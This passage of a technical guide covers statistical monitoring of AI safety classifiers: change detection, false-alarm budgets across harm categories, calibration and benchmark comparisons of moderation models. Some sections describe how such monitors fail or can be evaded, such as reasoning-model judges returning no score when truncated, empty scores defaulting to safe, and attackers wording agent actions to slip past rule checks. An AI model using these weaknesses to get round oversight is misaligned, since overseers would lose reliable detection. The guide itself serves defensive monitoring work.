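| 3 | 12 | 3.60 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.23 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 11 | 2.52 | 11.2 | 30.5 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 13 | 5.14 | 57.4 | 162.0 | 21.0 |

An hourly test with a 1% limit would need 15 flags in one hour to raise an alarm, so it would not have raised one anywhere in the table. But both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts have accumulated a good deal of evidence by the sixth hour.

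### How long until a false alarm

The operator raises the alarm when the CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts value reaches a threshold. For both methods, the average wait for a false alarm (the average run length) is at least as large as the threshold, so a threshold of 720 gives an average wait of at least 720 hours.

Longer run lengths add little delay. At 10 flags an hour, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.57 an hour on average, so the evidence takes about 12 hours to reach the threshold of 720. Doubling the threshold adds only about 1.2 hours. Halme and Koivunen cite a proof that, for long run lengths, no method can have a much shorter worst-case delay than this logarithmic relationship allows.

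In simulations of both methods with an average run length of 1,000 observations, CUSUM had the shorter worst-case delay, but Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when the change came later. That makes Shiryaev–Roberts attractive for a service that is expected to run normally for weeks before harm rates rise.

With an average run length of 720 hours, the first false alarm can come much sooner than 720 hours. The time until it occurs roughly follows an exponential distribution, so about one operator in ten would get a false alarm within the first 76 hours. With eight independent categories, each with an average run length of 720 hours, the first false alarm would come after about 90 hours on average.

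### E-processes and e-detectors

The plain product in the table is an e-process, a running measure of evidence. If nothing has changed, its average is at most 1 no matter when the operator decides to stop, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The product reached 21.0 in the sixth hour, so an operator who accepts a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm could have raised the alarm then.

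A plain product is a poor choice for a service that has been running for some time. At the normal rate of 7 flags an hour, the product typically shrinks by about 40% every hour. After 100 normal hours, it would take about 89 hours at the higher rate to get back to 1.

The operator can avoid this by dividing the initial value of 1 among all possible starting hours. If hour j gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), the shares add up to 1 and the result is still an e-process. But later hours get tiny shares. Hour 720 gets about 1/519,000, which adds about 23 hours to the delay in detecting a rise that begins then.

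An e-detector gives a full value of 1 to every hour when a rise could have started. If nothing has changed, its average may grow with time but never exceeds the expected number of hours monitored. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, both e-detectors, can detect a rise in the sixth month about as fast as one in the first week, but they will eventually raise a false alarm.

### Why a finite average run length allows a false discovery rate of one

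Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, studied the use of many such detectors to declare which streams (here, harm categories) have changed. They proved that any monitor with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate (FDR) and family-wise error rate (FWER) of one.

Suppose no harm rate ever rises. If the average wait for an alarm is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually, because any chance of never getting one would make the average infinite. When the alarm comes, the operator reports which categories have changed. Every category in that report is wrong, so the share of false declarations and the probability of at least one false declaration are both 100%.

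Running the monitor for longer doesn't help, because the first report is just as wrong after 10,000 hours as after 100. This is a worst case, and the first report may well be correct if harm does rise. But an operator using this kind of monitor can't promise an FDR of 10% "whenever the alarm sounds".

Limiting the FDR at each fixed time doesn't solve the problem. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested a method by Gandy and Lau that limits the FDR to 5% at any time chosen in advance. In simulations of 100 streams with no changes, the FDR was about 5% at steps 100, 200 and 400. But when monitoring stopped at the first declaration, or at step 400 if there was none, the FDR was 91%.

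### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error relative to the time spent monitoring, which they call the error over patience:

error over patience = highest possible value of (error when monitoring stops ÷ expected monitoring time)

Error over patience is the highest ratio of error to average time before stopping, across every pattern of changes and every stopping rule with a finite expected duration. The error can be the false discovery rate (FDR), the family-wise error rate (FWER) or the expected number of false declarations. If error over patience is at most α per hour, any rule that stops within B hours on average has an error of at most α times B.

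A limit on the error over patience is weaker than an ordinary error limit, because it allows more errors the longer the monitor runs. But it is more demanding than a minimum average run length, which only describes a service where nothing changes. It also covers the case where fraud has risen and the monitor wrongly reports a rise in harassment too.

E-detectors can be combined with two familiar corrections. With the Bonferroni correction, the monitor declares a rise in every category whose e-detector reaches K/β, where K is the number of categories and β is the permitted number of false declarations per hour.

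Suppose the operator expects to monitor the eight categories for 720 hours and accepts 0.1 false declarations on average over that time. Then β is 0.1/720, and the threshold is

8 × 720 / 0.1 = 57,600

This works because each e-detector averages at most 720 while its harm rate stays normal, so the sum of all eight averages at most 5,760. Each false declaration requires an e-detector value of at least 57,600. The expected number of false declarations therefore can't exceed 5,760/57,600, or 0.1. The calculation doesn't assume that the categories are independent.

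The average wait for the first false declaration is at least 7,200 hours, or 300 days, even if other categories really have risen. If self-harm flags rise from 7 to 10 an hour, detection takes about 19 hours. If self-harm were the only category monitored, the threshold would be 7,200 and detection would take about 16 hours, so monitoring the other seven categories delays detection by less than four hours.

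The same reasoning applies to a weighted budget. With the weights from the earlier example, weapons help has 25% of the budget and a threshold of 28,800, while hate speech has 2.5% and a threshold of 288,000. If evidence accumulates at the same speed in both, hate speech takes only about four hours longer to reach its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg version lowers the threshold when several categories have strong evidence. It finds the largest number r for which r categories reach K/(αr), and names those r. With α at 0.1/720, the threshold is 57,600 for naming one category, 28,800 for two, and 7,200 for all eight. If malicious code had a value of 40,000, fraud had 30,000 and the rest were low, this version would name both malicious code and fraud. The Bonferroni version would name neither, because it requires 57,600 for every category.

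The Benjamini–Hochberg version limits the false discovery rate (FDR) to 10%, but it doesn't limit the number of false declarations. Real rises in common harms can therefore make a false declaration about a rare one more likely, as in a pooled review queue. With eight categories, its lower threshold saves less than four hours at best, and nothing if only one harm has risen, so the Bonferroni version seems the better choice. An operator with hundreds of streams, because each category is also split by language and country, would gain more from the Benjamini–Hochberg version.

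### Getting the normal rate right

All these guarantees require the evidence factor to average at most 1 while the harm rate is normal. If the operator assumes a normal flag rate of 7 an hour but the true rate is 7.7, the factor averages 1.35 and the guarantees no longer hold.

Traffic also varies over the day. The operator can allow for this by calculating the factor from the number of flags expected in each particular hour. For an expected number m and a rise by a factor of c, the evidence factor is

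cˣ × e^(−(c − 1)m)

Dandapanthula and Ramdas applied this formula, with a rise of 75%, to simulated counts whose expected value depended on the previous count. They found that streams with low counts took longer to show a change, because the same proportional rise adds fewer events.

Flags can also come in clusters, which makes high counts more common than the Poisson model predicts. The factor may then average more than 1. A sensible check is to calculate the factor for several past months in which nothing went wrong.

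### What to count

The choice of stream can matter far more than the choice of correction. The next table gives the approximate time to detect a doubling of self-harm advice, from 125 to 250 outputs a day, in the running example. It uses the threshold of 57,600 and assumes Poisson counts and the bell-shaped score curves used earlier.

| What the operator counts | Normal hourly count | After doubling | Approximate delay |
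|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at a false positive rate of 1% | 421 | 425 | 23 days |
| Flags at a false positive rate of 0.0125% | 6.8 | 8.4 | 2.6 days |
| The same flags, if reviewers confirm them | 1.6 | 3.2 | 18 hours |
| Harmful outputs in a random sample of 1,000 a day | 0.005 | 0.010 | 227 days |

The detector with the strict threshold misses 69% of self-harm advice but reveals the doubling almost nine times as fast, because far fewer false alarms obscure it. An operator could therefore use one threshold for blocking outputs and a stricter one for watching the rate.

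Confirming the flags reduces the delay further, and reviewers would read only about 164 outputs a day. The random sample is much slower, but it can reveal harm that the detector doesn't recognise. If a new jailbreak produces self-harm advice in an unfamiliar style, the flag rate might not change.

### What naming the category costs

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the methods on 100 simulated streams of bell-shaped data. Some streams rose by half a standard deviation at step 101, and monitoring ended at step 400. The table shows how long each method took to identify 80% of the streams that had risen. The e-detector methods and SHEREF, the fixed-time method discussed below, were set to an error target of 5%.

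| Method | At least one false alarm when nothing changes | Steps to name 80%, 10 streams risen | Steps to name 80%, 50 streams risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-detectors with Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| E-detectors with Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate detectors, no correction for 100 streams | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |

Detection was fastest without a correction for the number of streams, but a false alarm was almost certain. Benjamini–Hochberg found most of the changes clearly faster than Bonferroni, but when 50 streams had risen, its first report came less than one step earlier.

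In a similar comparison, Gandy and Lau's method, with its limit tightened to allow for 400 steps, took about 38 steps to make its first report, compared with 29 for Benjamini–Hochberg with e-detectors. Two Bayesian methods did well when changes occurred at the assumed rate, but when nothing changed, one of them made a false report in 95% of runs.

A global alarm, which indicates only that something has changed, can combine evidence from all the streams. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested this on 50 streams. They set all methods to an average run length of about 1,000 steps and used a rise of 0.4 standard deviations. When five streams rose, a method that adds up the CUSUM statistics detected the change in about 37 steps, compared with 44 for Benjamini–Hochberg with e-detectors. When 25 rose, it took 8 steps, compared with 27.

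The disadvantage of naming the category is therefore greatest when many harms rise together, for example after an update that weakens all of a model's refusals. It is probably small when a jailbreak affects only one category.

An operator can use a global alarm alongside the separate Bonferroni alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that the global alarm can go off when the sum of the e-detectors reaches the same 57,600. If all eight Shiryaev–Roberts values were 8,000, the sum would be 64,000 and the operator would know that something had changed, though not which category. The probability of a false global alarm within the expected 720 hours is at most 10%. The separate alarms don't increase this probability, because when any category reaches 57,600, the sum does too.

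### Reports at fixed times

Some operators report on a schedule, such as at noon on the first of each month, rather than when an alarm occurs. For them, a limit on the FDR at each fixed time is enough. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) introduces SHEREF for this purpose. SHEREF divides each Shiryaev–Roberts value by the time elapsed, which turns it into an e-value for that moment, and then applies a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values.

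With eight categories and a 10% target, a single category needs a Shiryaev–Roberts value of 1,920 to raise an alarm after 24 hours, 57,600 after 720 hours and about 700,000 after a year. SHEREF is therefore faster than the e-detector method during the first 720 hours and slower afterwards. Even after a year, the higher threshold delays detection of a rise from 7 to 10 flags an hour by only about four hours.

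SHEREF also allows sensors to join or leave the network during monitoring, so an operator could add harm categories later, provided K is set from the start to the largest number of categories that will ever be monitored at once. The guarantee still holds when the sensors' data are dependent.

The guarantee doesn't cover an operator who stops at the first alarm. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulation where no changes occurred, SHEREF had an FDR of 0.15% at step 400 but 5.9% at the first declaration, above its 5% target. The excess was small here, but no theorem guarantees that it always will be.

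### Harm reports from 29 groups

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) monitors reports of harm instead of detector flags. After each new report, its method tests every group of people to see whether the group appears among the reports much more often than its share of the population would predict. A Bonferroni correction limits the probability of ever wrongly flagging any group.

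One version works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of vaccinated people, and the test checks whether it accounts for more than twice that share, or 20%, of the reports. With a moderate stake, each report from the group multiplies the evidence by 1.4, and each other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, these factors average 1, so the evidence is an e-process.

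Dai and colleagues applied the method to past American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% risk of ever flagging a group wrongly. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Researchers already knew these groups were at risk, so the analysis tested how quickly the method would flag them.

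Correcting for 29 groups raises the evidence needed for an alarm from 10 to 290, which more than doubles the threshold on a logarithmic scale. But when Dai and colleagues put the reports in 100 random orders, the correction delayed the first alarm only slightly. Much of the wait for an alarm may be the time it takes to adjust the test's stakes, which is needed with or without a correction.

Report rates can differ from harm rates because some groups may report harm more readily than others. If a group files at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, but may be up to 25% more likely than average to report a harm, its risk of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. An operator who monitors user complaints would need to make a similar allowance, since some harms are much more likely than others to prompt a complaint.

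### Monitoring with few human labels

Audited harm rates are expensive to measure because people must label the outputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from another model. Suppose that model labels 3% of a large sample as harmful. In a smaller sample that people also label, the model labels 4% as harmful and people label 2%. The model's rate is 2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 1%. This estimate still has random error, but it is right on average however inaccurate the model is.

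The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average error rate since launch exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which was 25% in most experiments. This is a high limit for a service that needs to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. At each step, the monitor received one human label and 15 unlabelled answers. The average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the human labels. With stronger labelling models, the monitor raised the alarm at about step 450.

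The additional labels therefore helped modestly. The method also averages over the whole period since launch, so the longer a service has run well, the longer a new problem takes to raise the average. It monitors a single error rate, so an operator with eight categories would have to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among them.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used sequential tests to look for social effects that nobody had specified in advance. They collected 137,154 posts made between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. A program sorted the posts into topics, such as using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it. Posts on both topics began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

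Dai and colleagues then designed a monitor called PuLSE that could have followed the posts as they appeared. It would have detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024, about six months before the model's behaviour was widely discussed in public. The researchers designed the monitor knowing what had happened, so this date is probably optimistic.

PuLSE raises two kinds of alert, and only one has a guarantee similar to FDR control. For that kind, it repeatedly tests whether the current list of topics still describes new posts well, and if not, it raises an alert and creates a new list. Each new list starts a new test with its own error allowance. The allowances add up to at most α, so the expected share of these alerts that are unnecessary is at most α at any time.

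Alerts about a growing topic, including the one for emotional engagement, have a different guarantee. PuLSE divides α among the topics it tracks, as Bonferroni does, which limits the probability of a false alert about any of them until someone changes the set of tracked topics. These limits apply to what people post, and forum users are not a representative sample of ChatGPT users. A rise in posts about therapy could reflect more people using ChatGPT for therapy, or the same number becoming more willing to write about it.

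## Testing the combined alarm and keeping it calibrated

An operator who has divided a 0.1% budget among eight detectors expects a combined false positive rate of at most 0.1%. The actual rate may be higher, for example because the calibration outputs were unlike live traffic, or because the live system cuts long answers short before passing them to a detector. To find out, the operator has to test the whole monitor:

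1. Run it on fresh ordinary traffic that played no part in training or calibration, with the same settings as in live service. Count the outputs that trigger a false alarm, and calculate the combined false positive rate with an interval.
2. If the rate is within the budget, leave every threshold where it is and run the monitor on labelled harmful outputs from each category. Record the share it catches in each.

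Both steps need the same thresholds, because almost any detector can catch most of the harm if it is allowed to raise enough false alarms. If the false alarm rate in the first step is too high, the operator should tighten the thresholds and repeat the step with new outputs.

The first step takes little human work because reviewers read only the outputs that the monitor flags. In a random sample of 30,000 outputs from the running example, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 31% would raise about 30 false alarms and 9 correct ones. It would miss about 20 harmful outputs, which is too few to affect the estimated false positive rate.

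### How many harmless outputs the test needs

If the false positive rate is r, the probability that n independent harmless outputs produce no false alarms is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 outputs, this is about 5%. An operator who sees no false alarms in 3,000 harmless outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, if n harmless outputs produce no false alarms, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n.

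A good monitor can easily fail this test. If its true rate of false alarms is 0.05%, half the limit, it still has a 78% chance of raising at least one in 3,000 outputs. With a larger sample, a monitor can raise a few false alarms and still pass. Each row in the table gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%.

| False alarms allowed | Harmless outputs needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.05% |
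|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 46% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |
| 20 | 29,100 | 94% |

The operator has to choose a row before the test. An operator who starts with 3,000 outputs, sees a false alarm and then extends the sample to 7,800 gives the monitor two chances to pass, which is another form of multiple testing.

Reporting an interval is more informative than reporting a pass. For example, 18 false alarms in 30,000 harmless outputs give a rate of 0.06%, with a 95% interval from about 0.036% to 0.095%. The same sample provides much weaker evidence about the individual detectors. To confirm that a single detector stays within its share of 0.0125%, the operator would need about 24,000 harmless outputs without any false alarm from it.

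These numbers assume independent outputs. If 3,000 outputs come from only 300 conversations, they may carry little more information than 300 independent outputs, and finding no false alarms would then only support a false alarm rate below about 1%. Taking one output per conversation avoids this problem.

Once the monitor is running, the operator can measure the false alarm rate more precisely by reviewing a random sample of its flags. Suppose it flags 1,311 outputs in a day, and reviewers find that 153 of 200 sampled flags are false. That suggests about 1,000 false alarms among 999,000 harmless outputs, or 0.1%, with an interval of roughly 0.092% to 0.107%. A day's shadow deployment can provide the same information before launch.

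### What an average detection rate hides

A monitor that never raises an alarm would pass the first step, so the second step matters just as much. For each category, the operator should record how many harmful outputs trigger any alarm. If reviewers receive alarms by category, the operator should also record how many of those outputs trigger an alarm for that category.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, 23 of them on model outputs. Its output test contains 100 harmful outputs in each of ten categories and 300 harmless ones. The table shows results for five systems, with 95% intervals in brackets. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "integrity and quality" includes requests such as how to steal a colleague's ideas.

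| System | False positive rate | Detection overall | Best category | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 0.7% (0.2–2.4) | 69.9% | Physical harm, 93% (86–97) | Harmful manipulation, 32% (24–42) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.7% (1.4–5.2) | 82.3% | Harm to minors, 96% (90–98) | Integrity and quality, 43% (34–53) |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.1% (0.0–1.3) | 90.3% | CBRN, 99.6% (96–100) | Sexual content, 67% (57–75) |
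| Lakera Guard | 14.0% (10.5–18.4) | 93.9% | Harm to minors, 100% (96–100) | Integrity and quality, 70% (60–78) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.0% (0.0–1.3) | 95.8% | Harm to minors, 100% (96–100) | Integrity and quality, 84% (76–90) |

An operator who chose omni-moderation for its overall detection rate of about 70% would catch only 32% of manipulative outputs. None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers manipulation, which probably explains much of the gap. The overall rate also depends on the test weighting every category equally. On a service where most harmful outputs were manipulative, it would be much closer to 32%.

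A sample of 300 harmless outputs is too small to confirm a very low false positive rate. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms, but the confidence interval for its rate still reaches 1.3%, which is 13 times the budget in the running example. The harmless texts are also unambiguously harmless, and Waibl and colleagues did not test any system on live traffic, which would include more borderline cases.

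The intervals for single categories are also wide, typically about 9 percentage points in either direction. Waibl and colleagues ran the test five times, which evens out changes in a system's verdicts on the same text but doesn't add new texts. With 400 examples per category instead of 100, the intervals would be about half as wide.

When an operator calculates a 95% interval for the detection rate in each of eight categories, there is about a one in three chance that at least one interval doesn't contain the true rate, if the errors are independent. The Bonferroni correction reduces that chance to about 5% by using 99.4% intervals. For a detector that catches 80 of 100 examples, the interval widens from 71–87% to about 67–89%.

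A detector can also perform very differently on prompts and outputs. When Waibl and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a detector, it caught 38% of the self-harm prompts but 89% of the self-harm outputs. A supplier's figures for prompts are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on outputs.

Finding enough harmful examples is the hardest part of the second step. In the running example, a random sample would need about 800,000 outputs to include 100 with self-harm advice. Using harmful outputs from past alarms would make the monitor's detection rate look close to 100%, because the monitor has already caught all of them. Better sources include user complaints, red-teaming and random samples of unflagged outputs. Operators can also write examples themselves, although these may be easier to detect than real ones.

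### Comparing monitors at the same total false positive rate

Under the alarm-if-any rule, adding a detector without changing the other thresholds can never lower the detection rate. To compare the larger monitor fairly with the smaller one, the operator has to tighten the thresholds until the larger monitor raises no more false alarms than the smaller one.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) made this comparison with seven monitors that check users' requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, then counted how many it missed out of 344 harmful requests that the model behind the monitors would answer. The best single monitor was gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that judges text against a written policy.

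| Monitor | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, each at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best single monitor with a looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair with averaged scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven together | 1% | 184 |

Loosening the single monitor's threshold to the best pair's 1.8% achieves 37 of the 45 requests that the pair seems to gain by adding a second monitor. The other eight may be noise, because between 17% and 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed from one run to the next, and Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs.

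When the total false alarm rate was limited to 1%, no pair of monitors beat the best single monitor under the alarm-if-any rule. Averaging the scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs. All seven monitors together did worse than the best one, presumably because the weaker monitors used up some of the allowed false alarms without catching much that the best one missed.

The overlap between the monitors' errors helps to explain this. The best pair's combined false alarm rate was 1.8%, close to the 1.99% expected if their false alarms had been independent, so overlap did little to reduce the total. Misses overlapped more, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would. Combining similar monitors can therefore add together most of their false alarms while still missing many of the same requests.

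### Two model judges or a rule and a judge

Detectors that work in different ways may miss fewer of the same cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text. The others were language-model judges that read each action and gave a verdict. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

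Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 actions). The rules missed 13.4%, so if their misses were independent of those of one of these judges, 1.4% would have got past both the rules and that judge. The actual figure was 1.3% (7 actions).

This is a good reason to consider a simple rule as the second detector for a harm, such as a pattern that recognises card numbers, used alongside a model that looks for leaked personal data. But Yang does not claim to have proved that rules and judges err independently. On one of the three collections of actions, which covered areas the rules were not designed for, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. On another team's test set, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between independence and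 the maximum possible. Nobody was trying to evade the checks in these tests, and an attacker who knew the rules could word an action to avoid them.

Yang's comparison doesn't hold false alarms constant, so it can't show which pair is better for a given number of them. The two judges raised 18 and 16 false alarms on 379 harmless actions. Under the alarm-if-any rule, the pair would have raised between 18 and 34 (4.7% to 9.0%), depending on how many they had in common. Yang reports that the rules and a judge from another company, DeepSeek, each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, with six actions flagged by both. Together they would have raised 28 false alarms (11.4%), compared with 6.9% for either alone.

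In both Karne's and Yang's studies, the detectors all looked for the same harms. The results are a reason not to add a third general safety classifier, but they don't show that covering a new category is worthless, because a detector for a new harm can catch outputs that the others would almost always miss. The comparison at a fixed total rate is still useful for a new category because it shows how much detection the existing categories lose when the new one is added.

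### When the traffic changes

A monitor that passes its test can later exceed its false-alarm budget if the traffic changes. In Karne's results, thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations. An operator who calibrated on WildChat and then received traffic like LMSYS-Chat-1M would have had at least twice as many false alarms as planned.

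Recalibrating solves this, but the monitors then miss more harm. To flag only 1% of the LMSYS prompts, Karne needed thresholds that flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. With those thresholds, one of the monitors, WildGuard, missed 258 of the 344 harmful requests, up from 177. The operator should therefore measure detection again after every recalibration.

A drift monitor can detect that traffic has changed without anyone labelling outputs. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, the monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. In a large experiment, it detected 87% of the changes. When it used 100 scores, it detected them about 40 texts after the change on average. The changes were easy to detect because the prompts switched abruptly from harmless to mostly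 harmful. In a live service, a new kind of text would usually be a small share of the traffic.

The drift monitor also raises false alarms and needs calibrating. In the study, its false alarm rate on mixed traffic meant to resemble a live service was 5.4 times as high until it was recalibrated on representative traffic. This was an exploratory test with one classifier and 3,768 prompts. These false alarms concern changes in the scores rather than the content of a single output, but, as in Karne's comparison, they occurred because the harmless text used for calibration was too uniform.

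Even without this increase, the drift monitor would be too sensitive for a large service. It raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of streams of 500 harmless prompts with no change, depending on the classifier. A million outputs a day make 2,000 such streams, so at 2.0% the operator would get about 40 false alarms a day. A larger window and a threshold set on whole weeks of normal traffic would work better.

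A drift alarm can't show whether the detectors have become less accurate. For example, a school holiday may change the scores without affecting the false positive rate. After an alarm, the operator should review a sample of recent flags and recalibrate only if the false positive rate has changed.

Automatic recalibration without new labels is risky. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tried giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the method could distinguish the calibration examples from the new traffic so easily that it gave every calibration example the minimum weight. The reweighting then had no useful effect, and the method gave no warning of this. Simplifying the representation of the texts helped, but the study measured the improvement on only one kind of change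 in traffic.

### When a detector changes

Operators who use a detector through another company's service may not know when the detector has changed. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus for 112 batches of judgments, but an older version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model-name field in the response. An operator should therefore log the model name returned with every call, because the configuration file only shows which model the operator requested.

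A detector's false alarm rate can change a lot even when the model's name stays the same. Two sets of judgments recorded as coming from the same version of Claude Sonnet contained 6 and 76 false alarms on the same 379 harmless actions, or 1.6% and 20%. The two sets used different instructions and grouped the actions differently, and the first set has no log to verify which model produced it. Still, an operator who rewrites a detector's prompt or starts sending it outputs in batches should retest it as if it were a new detector.

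A fixed set of labelled texts is useful after such changes because the operator can see which verdicts changed. It shouldn't replace the fresh sample of ordinary traffic, because if the team keeps adjusting thresholds and prompts until the fixed set looks good, the results on that set will become too optimistic.

### When a detector returns no score

A detector that fails can look like one that has found nothing. Some language models reason at length before giving a verdict, so a low limit on response length may cut them off before they produce a score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* found that monitoring code then assigned the empty response a default score. If that default is low, the monitor treats an unchecked output as safe.

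Three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each when limited to 16 tokens. With simple, harmless prompts, half of o3's responses were valid at a limit of about 46 tokens. With harmful prompts that included added text designed to fool a classifier, o3 needed a limit of about 117 tokens for half of its responses to be valid. The study measured this difference only for o3 and didn't separate the effects of harmfulness, length and the added text.

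A limit between those two values would be particularly dangerous because a test on ordinary traffic might not reveal the problem. With a limit of 80 tokens, for example, the detector would score most of the simple harmless prompts but return no score for most of the harmful ones.

Results from Waibl and colleagues show the same tendency in another model. On jailbreak prompts, gpt-oss-20b gave a verdict for 93% of the harmless prompts but only 77% of the harmful ones. It caught 70% of the harmful prompts for which it gave a verdict. Counting the missing verdicts as misses lowers the detection rate to about 54%. Waibl and colleagues exclude missing verdicts from their rates but report how many there were.

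Treating every missing score as an alarm is safer but can use up the error budget. If each of eight detectors fails independently on 0.1% of outputs, about 0.8% of outputs lack at least one score. That would add about 8,000 alarms a day in the running example, compared with a budget of 1,000 false alarms. The operator can call the detector again to reduce this number, but a response that was too long for the detector will probably fail again unless the limit is raised.

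If the score is still missing after that, the monitor should record "not checked" for that category, and the operator can decide what to do for each harm. For example, the operator might hold an output that has no weapons score but release one that has no harassment score. The operator should also track the share of missing scores for each detector and regularly test each detector with a known harmful text, which should get a high score.

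### Testing a second-stage review

Many monitors send their alarms to a person or a slower model before acting on them. The operator then has to measure the error rates before and after this second stage. Suppose the first stage raises 1,000 false alarms and 311 correct ones a day, and the reviewers close 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly close 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 50 false alarms and 280 correct ones. Precision rises from 24% to 85%, while the share of all harmful outputs that the system catches falls from 31% to 28%.

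The first-stage rate still matters if users have to wait for the review. In this example, 1,000 harmless answers a day arrive late, although the reviewers block only 50 of them.

Alarms closed by mistake are easy to miss because nobody looks at them again. Here the reviewers close 981 alarms a day, 31 of which are for harmful outputs. A second person who rechecked a random 300 of the closed alarms would find about nine or ten harmful outputs. The operator can also add known harmful outputs to the queue without telling the reviewers. This is especially useful for rare harms, since a reviewer who has closed a hundred false weapons alarms in a row may well close the next alarm too quickly.

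The operator also has to decide how to count an output that a detector neither passes nor blocks. One of Yang's judges returned "review" for 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4% when these counted as caught and 9.8% when they did not, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. Qwen3Guard has a similar middle verdict, "controversial". It detected 95.8% of harmful outputs when that verdict counted as harmful and 88.8% when it didn't. Sending an output to review should count as catching it only if someone reviews it before the user sees it, and the final detection rate should account for the reviewers' mistakes.

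### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms rise in most categories | Traffic has changed, or the calibration outputs were too uniform | Review a random sample of flags, then recalibrate on recent harmless outputs |
| False alarms rise in one category | The detector's model or prompt has changed | Compare the logged model names and rerun the fixed test set |
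| One category stops raising alarms | The monitor reads missing scores as safe | Count missing scores and send a known harmful text |
| The average detection rate is good, but users report one kind of harm | The average hides a weak category | Measure each category separately, with an interval |
| A new detector finds more harm but also raises more false alarms | The total false positive rate has risen | Compare both versions at the same total rate |
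| Reviewers close nearly every alarm | The harm is rare, the threshold is too loose, or reviewers are missing harm | Recheck a sample of closed alarms and add known harmful outputs to the queue |
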